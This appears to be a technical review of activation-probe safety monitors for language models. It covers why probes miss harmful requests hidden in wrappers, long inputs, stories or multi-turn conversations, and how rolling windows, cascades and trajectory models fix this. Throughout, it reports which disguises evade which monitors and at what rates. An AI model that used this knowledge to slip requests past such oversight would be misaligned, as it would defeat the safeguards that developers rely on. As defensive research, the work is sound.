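These readings may be less informative in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that ablating a refusal direction made all four of its reasoning models answer harmful requests more often, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The ablation also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30% of their original level. A lower reading along one direction could therefore reflect changes in the reasoning as well as a weaker tendency to refuse.

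Whether a model refuses may be largely determined before its long reasoning begins. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a probe at the first reasoning token closely predicts whether the model will ultimately refuse or comply. A monitor using this probe could act before the context grows, but it would miss cases where a later sentence changes the outcome.

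## Why does a probe that reads one position miss requests?

A probe at the last token of a prompt works only if the model has carried evidence of harm to that token and the probe has learned to recognise it there. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) attributes missed requests mainly to evidence not reaching the last token, while *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al.) attributes them to the probe not having learned to recognise the evidence.

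### The same requests, plain and wrapped

Doda tested probes of the kind used in SafeSwitch, a safety system whose second stage can refuse a request but runs only if a probe at the last prompt token flags it. The probes were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested them on harmful SorryBench requests that were not in the training data, both in plain form and in wrappers, with 900 wrapped prompts in all. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest, whose safe questions contain alarming words.

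| Prompts flagged by the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The same probes caught at least 96% of plain requests from two other test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests alone don't explain the drop.

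Doda argues that lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, since the probes already flag many harmless prompts. That holds for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but the test included no harmless requests inside wrappers. We therefore can't tell from it whether wrappers shift the scores of harmful and harmless requests by a similar amount, which a separate threshold for wrapped prompts would correct, or make the two sets of scores more alike, which it would not.

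### What the probe reads

The probes compress each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 and classify the result. To test whether this bottleneck was too narrow, Doda widened it to 1,024. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, hardly changed in Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo. A wider probe can use more directions, but training on plain prompts does not teach it to use the ones that matter for wrapped prompts.

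Doda next measured how much of a direction **d** the probe can read. If Π projects a vector onto the 64 dimensions that the probe uses, the share is

$$E(\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\lVert \Pi \mathbf{d} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2}$$

For a probe that reads only the first of two numbers, the share for the direction (3, 4) is 9/25, or 36%.

Only 2.4 to 3.5% of the direction from plain harmless prompts to missed wrapped prompts lay within what the probe reads. This small share is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the direction from harmless to harmful training prompts, which the probe detects very well, had a share of only 9.0 to 12.6%. The expected share for a random direction is 64/4,096, or 1.6%, by the rule that *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses as a baseline for a similar measurement. The share was therefore about six to eight times the chance level for the training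 direction, and about twice the chance level or less for the direction of the missed prompts.

The second direction also includes every other difference between a long wrapped prompt and a short ordinary one, such as length and style. Most of that direction could lie outside the probe's dimensions even if the wrapper left the harm signal intact.

Doda also compared the wrapped prompts that the probe caught with those it missed. The difference between their averages had a cosine of 0.32 to 0.39 with the training direction, or 0.68 to 0.78 when measured only in the dimensions that the probe reads. Doda takes this as a sign of a shortcut, in which the probe catches wrapped prompts only if they still resemble plain harmful ones. But some of the alignment was bound to appear, because the probe had sorted the prompts into caught and missed using only those dimensions.

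### Does the probe detect the request earlier in the prompt?

To test whether the probe could detect the harm before the last token, Doda ran the same probe at every token of the missed prompts. A search found the original request word for word in 87 of the 250 missed prompts in Llama, 65 of 118 in Mistral and 127 of 328 in OLMo. In all of these, the probe's score crossed the threshold within the request. The highest score there averaged 0.998 in Llama and Mistral and 0.946 in OLMo, but the score at the last token averaged 0.12 to 0.17. When the request was the whole prompt, the last-token score averaged at least 0.89.

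Doda concludes that the probe can detect the request where it occurs, but the evidence fades by the last token. However, the harmless XSTest prompts show the same pattern. In Llama, the highest score in each prompt also averaged 0.998, and the last-token score averaged 0.229. A high score somewhere in a request is therefore poor evidence that the probe recognised harm. A better test would replace the harmful request with a harmless one in the same place in the same wrapper.

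This also explains why a monitor can't simply take the maximum of the probe's scores over all tokens. In all three models, the maximum flagged every wrapped harmful prompt and every harmless XSTest prompt. The probe had learned only from last tokens, so its scores elsewhere are unreliable, and the maximum keeps the worst error. If each token of a 20-token harmless prompt had an independent 20% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one would cross it is

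$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

Template tokens could make this worse. Those before the user's text have the same activations in every prompt, because a token's activations depend only on itself and the tokens before it. If one of them crosses the threshold, a probe that takes the maximum over positions will flag every prompt.

Taking the maximum score across tokens can work if the probe is trained that way. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes that use the highest-scoring tokens and obtained an average AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 on datasets left out of training.

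### The trajectory model

Doda's alternative looks at the whole sequence of activations in the user's text:

1. Principal component analysis compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers, along the directions in which the training activations vary most.
2. Two hidden Markov models learn what sequences of these numbers look like, one from plain harmful prompts and one from plain harmless prompts. Such a model assumes that the sequence switches between a few hidden states, here two, and that each state produces numbers around its own average.
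3. For a new prompt, the detector compares how well the two models fit the sequence.
4. It flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold, which Doda chose using only the plain training prompts.

The score for a sequence *z* of *T* tokens is

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z)\right]$$

If a 50-token prompt has a log-likelihood of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,100 under the harmless one, its score is 100/50 = 2, so it looks more like a harmful prompt than a harmless one. Dividing by the number of tokens, *T*, stops the score from growing just because the prompt is longer.

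| Model | Probe's misses recovered | Wrapped harmful requests caught | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 106 of 118 | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 310 of 328 | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught more wrapped requests than the probe and raised fewer false alarms. Lowering the probe's threshold could not have done both. But the trajectory model may be detecting the wrapper, because every wrapped prompt in the test was harmful. Longer XSTest prompts also tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.48), and wrappers make prompts longer.

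Luo and colleagues showed how misleading this kind of test can be. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, with schemes such as base64, their attention-based score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded both groups, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. A simple statistic about the mix of characters, which doesn't measure harm, had done even better on the first test, with an AUROC of at least 0.997.

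It is also unclear whether token order matters. Because the model has only two states, its score may behave much like an average over tokens, and the rise and fall that Doda describes may contribute little. Shuffling the activations before scoring them would test this. Doda presents the model as a diagnostic tool, not a detector to deploy.

David and Fomin's results suggest that reading one position explains only part of the misses. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at the last token averaged an AUROC of 0.897 on nine datasets with harmful prompts, each left out of training in turn. Four kinds of probe that read every token averaged 0.920 to 0.934. The gain was below 0.01 in Qwen3.5-9B, and in Gemma 4 12B two of the four did slightly worse than the last-token probe.

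### Probes trained on too little variety

Wang and colleagues found large failures without any wrappers. They trained each probe on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was at least 98.8%. On new datasets, the same probes flagged these shares of the prompts:

| Model and harmful training set | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
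|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The paper's reported accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points combine two kinds of error. On a test set of only harmful prompts, accuracy is the detection rate, and it fell by 56 to 99 points. On Dolly, accuracy is 100% minus the false positive rate, and it fell by 4 to 21 points.

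With near-zero accuracy on HarmBench, the probes called almost every prompt harmless. A drop in all scores probably doesn't explain this, because it should also have made false positives rarer, and the probes flagged 5 to 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly in 14 of 28 comparisons, which covered seven models, two training sets and two harmful test sets.

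Changing the probe did not help much. Probes at the first, middle and last layers caught 23 to 46% of AdvBench in three models, and base and chat models gave similar results. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, much as the original type of classifier did.

The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of the safe XSTest questions, which suggests that they had learned trigger words as well as the form of a request. Odd phrases in the harmless rewrites, such as "make a bread", weaken the evidence about form, because paraphrasing the rewrites may have removed these phrases as well as the original structure.

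When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of the prompts in two harmless and two harmful datasets. But asking the question may change what the model computes, so its answer could rely on information that is absent from the activations the probe normally reads.

David and Fomin appended a short instruction to classify the input, read the activations at its end and then removed it, so the reply to the user stayed the same. Training probes at this position raised their average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen. An instruction to sort the input into "A" or "B", with no mention of harm, raised it about as much. But with the false positive rate fixed at 1%, the instruction that named the real classes raised the average detection rate in Llama by 19.6 points, while the "A" or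 "B" version lowered it by 8.4. The information a probe can find at the last token therefore depends partly on the task the model is about to perform there.

### Did the representation move, or was the probe poorly trained?

A probe may have captured harmfulness correctly and then failed because a new context moved the signal. Or it may have relied on wording or format from the start, in which case its good results came from an easy test. The explanations predict different results:

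| Test | The signal moved | The probe never captured harm |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe on plain harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording | Works | Fails |
| Same activations, but a probe trained on more varied data without the new context | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| New probe trained on matched pairs in the new context, at the same position | Works after a rotation, fails if the groups have merged | Works |

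Poor training is the better explanation for the failures Wang and colleagues found. Fomin also probed the last layer of the same Llama model, but trained each probe on every dataset except the one used for testing. These probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench, compared with 15 to 42% for Wang and colleagues' narrowly trained probes, and 42.8% of HarmBench, compared with 8 to 29%. They flagged only 0.4% of Dolly. The studies differ in details such as the type of classifier, but such a large improvement on AdvBench shows that much of the information was already in the activations.

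Even a probe trained on varied data can do worse on a new dataset. Fomin's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test data, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. However, removing the features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop.

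The best position also varied between datasets. Reading the last template token instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%. But it lowered detection from 71% to 29% on a set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model processes).

Results from Luo and colleagues also suggest that training matters. They trained three kinds of classifier on the same attention features, and all reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on the original data. On paraphrased, translated and otherwise altered prompts, the average AUROC fell to 0.55 for logistic regression, 0.64 for a linear support vector machine and 0.75 for a method based on decision trees. Because the features were identical, the differences between the classifiers must come from what each had learned. The drop in all three could still come from a change in the features.

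The evidence for wrapped requests is more mixed. Doda's probes scored the same request lower once it had a wrapper, so the wrapper must have changed the activation in dimensions that the probes read. Those dimensions might represent harm, or they might represent a request's short, direct form, which a wrapper also removes. The false alarms on XSTest suggest that the probes relied at least partly on wording. In Luo and colleagues' matched comparison, wrappers brought the scores of harmful and harmless requests closer together. This is better evidence of a real change, though only for one fixed score.

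Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, come closest to the third test. They wrote pairs of requests that differ in a few words, one harmful and one harmless, and placed both in the same wrapper, drawn from a pool of 261. Probes trained on these pairs, including linear probes that read only the last token, made fewer ranking errors as the models grew in all five model families. So a wrapper doesn't necessarily erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests at that position. But these were base models, and every example ended with the same refusal. The test set also held out pairs of requests but not wrappers, so a probe trained this way might still fail on a new kind of wrapper.

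*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a similar fix for probes that detect whether a model is being tested. A standard probe classified 94.5% of ordinary prompts rewritten in a test format as tests. Training on pairs that separated format from purpose corrected this error.

Developers can also check a probe without any attacks, by testing how well it separates two collections of harmless prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at an early layer separated two such collections with an AUROC of 0.866 but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, so it was mostly detecting topic. A probe at a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 prompts from an attack designed to adapt to the defences.

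## Which monitors hold up when the signal moves?

The right repair for a failing monitor depends on what has changed. When a long document surrounds a harmful request, the evidence of harm may still be present at the request's tokens, in which case the monitor only needs a better way to combine its scores. A new threshold is enough after an offset, but after a convergence the monitor needs other evidence, such as the model's reply or a second model's judgement. HARC changes the model itself, while the designs below leave it unchanged.

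### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. For example, a request to explain how a well-known breach happened counts as harmless.

They list 3,175 training prompts, made up of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. They also trained on harmless questions and conversations about security, but not on long inputs. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a short request placed before, after or between large amounts of public code. The researchers removed long attacks whose request had appeared in the training data.

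Each probe has one threshold, chosen to minimise a weighted average of its error rates:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The researchers set the threshold on short prompts only, so the long and multi-turn tests show whether it carries over.

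The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts from their text. An attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token. The "stories" are short attacks that another model rewrote as narratives.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Stories missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
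|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, rolling window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

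Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error, but the type of probe mattered far more than the starting point.

### Why an average loses a short request

Suppose the scores of harmless tokens follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 4. On its own, the request has an average score of 4. Inside an input of 900,000 tokens, it raises the average by only

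$$\frac{20 \times 4}{900{,}000} \approx 0.00009$$

If the token scores are independent, the average of 900,000 harmless tokens varies by about 0.001 from one input to the next. That is roughly 12 times the change the request causes, so no threshold on the average can reliably detect the request.

Learned weights help only to a limited extent, because the harmless tokens dilute them as they dilute attention in guard models. Even if the probe gives each token of the request 1,000 times the weight of a harmless token, the average rises only to about 0.09.

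Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, because adding harmless text doesn't lower the highest score. But the highest score among harmless tokens rises with length. It is typically about 2.5 for 100 tokens and about 4.8 for 900,000. A threshold of 3.5 would work well on short prompts but flag nearly every long one. In the Gemini study, the attention probe that used the maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

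A rolling window is a compromise. The probe averages the scores within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here *v* is a token's score and α its learned weight. If the weights are equal, a window inside the request in the example still averages 4. Averaging ten independent scores divides their standard deviation by √10, so the highest harmless window falls from about 4.8 to about 1.5, and a threshold between 1.5 and 4 separates the request from the harmless text. The real gain is smaller, because neighbouring tokens have related scores and the learned weights can let one token dominate a window.

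The rolling window therefore corrects for dilution. But these long attacks were explicit requests placed in unrelated code, so the test does not cover cases where earlier text changes how the model interprets the request, as in Lampinen and colleagues' role-play conversations.

Aggregation also helps with small changes to the wording. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes, found that a typo shifts the activation strongly at the affected token but much less at later ones. In its tests, probes that read many positions lost at most 0.5 percentage points when the errors were local. When the errors were spread across the prompt, even the probes that used attention or the maximum lost about 3.8 points.

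The multi-turn results are less encouraging. The selected probe missed 26.3% of these attacks. The maximum missed only 2.7%, but it also flagged 70.5% of harmless conversations about security, so it was mostly detecting the topic. Each window covers only ten tokens. The activations of those tokens can reflect earlier turns, but the probe had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn that pattern from.

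In the stories, individual tokens often still seem to carry evidence of harm. The maximum token score missed 3.9% of the stories, compared with 42.5% for the rolling window, and flagged only 1.9% of ordinary short prompts. A developer might therefore use different rules for short and long inputs. But the maximum also flagged 17.4% of short harmless security questions. The study did not include harmless requests rewritten as stories, so it is unclear whether the probe was reacting to harm or to security terms in a story. None of these designs solves the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence.

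### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a service receives a million long requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The averaged probe would catch 0.87% of the harmful requests, or about 9, and wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. Flagging 0.5% of all requests at random would catch about 5 harmful ones. The selected probe would catch about 970 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 12,300 harmless ones.

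| Probe | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Selected rolling-window probe | 970 | 12,300 | 7% |
| Rolling-window probe, stricter threshold | 900 | 3,700 | 20% |

The last row comes from an earlier version of the threshold rule, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that rule, the same type of probe missed 10.0% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts. It would catch about 100 times as many harmful requests as the averaged probe in the table, with fewer false alarms. But the stricter threshold raised the probe's miss rate to 16.7% on short attacks and 39.4% on multi-turn ones.

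The false-alarm rates are rough estimates because the test had only 812 long harmless prompts. The three rates correspond to 4, 10 and 3 false alarms. The true rate for the selected probe could plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.3%, or about 6,000 to 22,600 false alarms in a million requests. The difference in attacks caught is far too large to be due to chance.

Even at the stricter threshold, four out of five alarms would be false. That is too many for a monitor that blocks requests by itself, but it may be acceptable for one that sends them for a second check.

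### Varied training data and new thresholds

A developer can also train the probe on the conditions in which it will run. An ordinary attention probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts after Kramár and colleagues added long inputs to its training data. This is about as good as the rolling window, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory, so the system has to keep moving them in and out. The rolling window gives most of the benefit with training on short inputs.

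The researchers also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design, which also relies on maxima, missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. The search used some long inputs to score the designs, but the final probe was trained without them.

Harmless examples matter as much as attacks when training and testing a probe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes that detect instructions hidden in text an agent processes. A standard probe flagged a median of 80% of harmless prompts matched to the attacks. Training with matched harmless examples reduced this to 17% in applications seen in training, and from 57% to 22% in new ones. The same classifier trained on standard data still flagged most of the matched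 prompts, so the improvement came from the data. Standard tests would have missed the problem, because all the probes had an AUROC near 1 on them.

Varied training data can therefore correct a probe that learned the wrong features. It can also help with a rotation if the data include the new condition, but it cannot undo a convergence.

An offset takes less work to correct, if the developer notices it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied how probes behave when their model is updated. The false positive rate at the old threshold moved while AUROC changed little, so a check based on AUROC missed most of the failures. Estimating the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of the damaging updates. A general test for changes in the data did too, but it also flagged about half of the harmless updates.

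Developers could run the same check for each language or type of conversation. But it would miss a convergence in which only the harmful scores fall, because the false positive rate would not change. Developers would need harmful examples from the new condition to find that failure.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade handles most requests with a classifier that needs little compute and sends the rest to one that needs much more. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier is a probe with two thresholds. The system allows a request that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a language model. With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, it would allow a request that scores −5, flag one that scores 6, and send one that scores 1 to the language model.

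The best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of requests passed on to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Most of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is clearer than the accuracy gain.

Another arrangement sends every request that the probe flags to Flash. In the example with a million long requests, the selected probe would flag about 13,300. Flash missed 6.1% of long attacks and flagged 0.7% of long harmless prompts. If its errors were independent of the probe's, Flash would flag about 910 harmful requests and 90 harmless ones among those 13,300. This is a best case, because a harmless request that resembles an attack may mislead both classifiers.

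Different kinds of classifier seem to have different weaknesses. Fomin tested a classifier trained on Llama's activations against Llama Guard on about 105,000 prompts. The activation classifier caught more jailbreak attacks (71% vs. 29%), while Llama Guard caught more plain harmful requests (97% vs. 70%). Their false positive rates differed, so these figures don't show which is better overall.

A cascade can help when scores converge, because the language model rereads the text and doesn't depend on the probe's direction. But the probe must first pass the request on. The averaged probe gives a long attack almost the same score as a long harmless prompt, so a lower threshold that lets harmless prompts through would let the attack through too.

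### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads every layer and keeps scoring while the model writes its reply, so it can catch a request that looks harmless until the model starts to answer. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal often returns during replies, which suggests that replies are a good place to monitor.

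Such a probe is awkward to train because the label applies to the whole exchange, while the harm may appear only near the end. Two exchanges can start with the same harmless text and only one become harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single high-scoring token matters less, and then weight the training error at each position by the exponential of its smoothed score. If three positions have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 4, the last receives 99.8% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring false alarm.

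In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window, because it needs to store only one number:

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to defeat the safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the version that read all layers, and the rate was higher for versions that read fewer. The probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the Haiku classifier work well together because their errors overlap less than those of the Haiku classifier and a second text classifier.

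In the final system, the probe screens all traffic. If its score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The researchers ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those refusals may have been justified, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system needs about 1% additional compute.

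People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, and no single method obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. The previous system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%. This suggests that the newer system is more secure, but one vulnerability is too few to measure by how much.

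The deployment is good evidence that a probe can screen real traffic with little compute, but it doesn't show whether the probe works on very long inputs. The probe's accuracy tests cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, a small fraction of the length of the inputs in the Gemini tests.

Anthropic has since used similar designs for cybersecurity. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that a probe screens all of Claude Opus 5's traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. Four categories suit cybersecurity better than a single boundary between harmful and harmless, because the same skill can serve attack or defence.

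### Following change from turn to turn

A monitor can also track how the activations change during a conversation. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, do this for agents that hold private information, such as a patient's medical history. After each turn, they subtract the previous activation from the new one and call the difference the activation velocity. A probe with weights **w** scores each difference, and the monitor adds up the scores:

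$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{a}_k - \mathbf{a}_{k-1}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{a}_t - \mathbf{a}_0)$$

When the score adds up the changes in the component along **w**, the intermediate activations cancel. If the component starts at 2 and then goes to 3, 5 and 9, the changes are 1, 2 and 4, and their sum is 7, which is 9 minus 2. The score therefore depends only on the starting and current values.

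This subtraction corrects an offset present when the conversation starts, perhaps because of the system prompt, but not one that builds up later, for example because the conversation gets longer.

The main test used 80 conversations of 20 turns each, with half of the conversations used for training. Some of the simulated users tried to extract information that the agent should not disclose to an insurer. In three models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, the monitor detected every attack in the test set by the third turn, with few false alarms. A gradual attack has barely begun by then, so the monitor may have been detecting the attacking software's writing style.

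The threshold chosen on the training conversations did not carry over perfectly to other types of attack. With it, the monitor detected every attack, but took up to seven turns. A threshold of zero reduced this to at most five turns but prolonged a false alarm in one harmless conversation.

A harder test used 450 attacks, each splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, and 450 harmless conversations. Accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, and Das and Fioretto suggest training a separate probe for each kind.

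It is unclear how much the velocity itself contributes. The multi-turn comparison included text-based guards but not an ordinary probe trained on the same conversations. A probe trained on displacement from the starting point performed about as well as the velocity probe. It missed two attacks and raised no false alarms, while the velocity probe missed no attacks and raised one false alarm.

The study also shows the limits of a single harm probe. A probe trained on general harmful requests never exceeded 65% accuracy on the privacy task, and the directions for two different privacy tasks were nearly perpendicular.

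### Following the reply token by token

Doda's trajectory model follows activations through the prompt. The system of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, follows them through the reply instead. It first learns where harmful and harmless instructions lie in eight layers, using 10,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless examples. For each new token, it compares the distances to the two groups:

$$r = d_{\text{harmless}} - d_{\text{harmful}}$$

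Each *d* is a squared distance, scaled by how much the group varies in each direction. For example, if each activation is a single number, the harmful group could have a mean of 4 and the other group a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. An activation at 3 then gives 9 − 1 = 8, so it is much closer to the harmful group.

The system averages this score over eight tokens and the eight layers, then smooths it over time. If the result stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, generation pauses and a language model checks whether the prompt and partial reply are safe. If it finds them safe, the system resets the score and generation continues.

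Liu and colleagues tested 12 types of attack on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average success rate fell from 52–75% to 2–10%. For attacks that translate the request into other languages, it fell from 21–38% to 1–3%, and for an indirect multi-turn attack, it fell from 68–85% to 5–14%. The multi-turn result seems more hopeful than Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that harmful replies can look harmless late in a conversation, but Liu and colleagues did not test the gradual escalation that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied.

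Without the judge, false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. On XSTest's harmless questions, the activation monitor called the judge about once for every two prompts, so it was still sensitive to alarming words. When the researchers removed the monitor and had the judge check the reply every 40 tokens, the false alarm rate stayed the same, but the average delay rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds per prompt. The monitor therefore saves time, but its contribution to detection is uncertain because the researchers did not report how many attacks the version without it stopped.

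Reading the reply helps when a disguise hides harm in the prompt but the model has to express that harm in its answer. However, detection comes only after the model has started to write. The system stopped the reply after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, and after about 86 for one kind of nested role-play. To keep users from seeing any of a harmful reply, a service would have to hold back the first part of every reply.

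A monitor can track how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer before the model replies. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) record which harmless reference prompts lie closest to a new prompt at each layer, and flag unusual sequences. They found that attacks often start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers, so a probe at one late layer could miss them. In Llama 2, their detector caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. It needs no examples of attacks for training, so it depends less on any one type of disguise.
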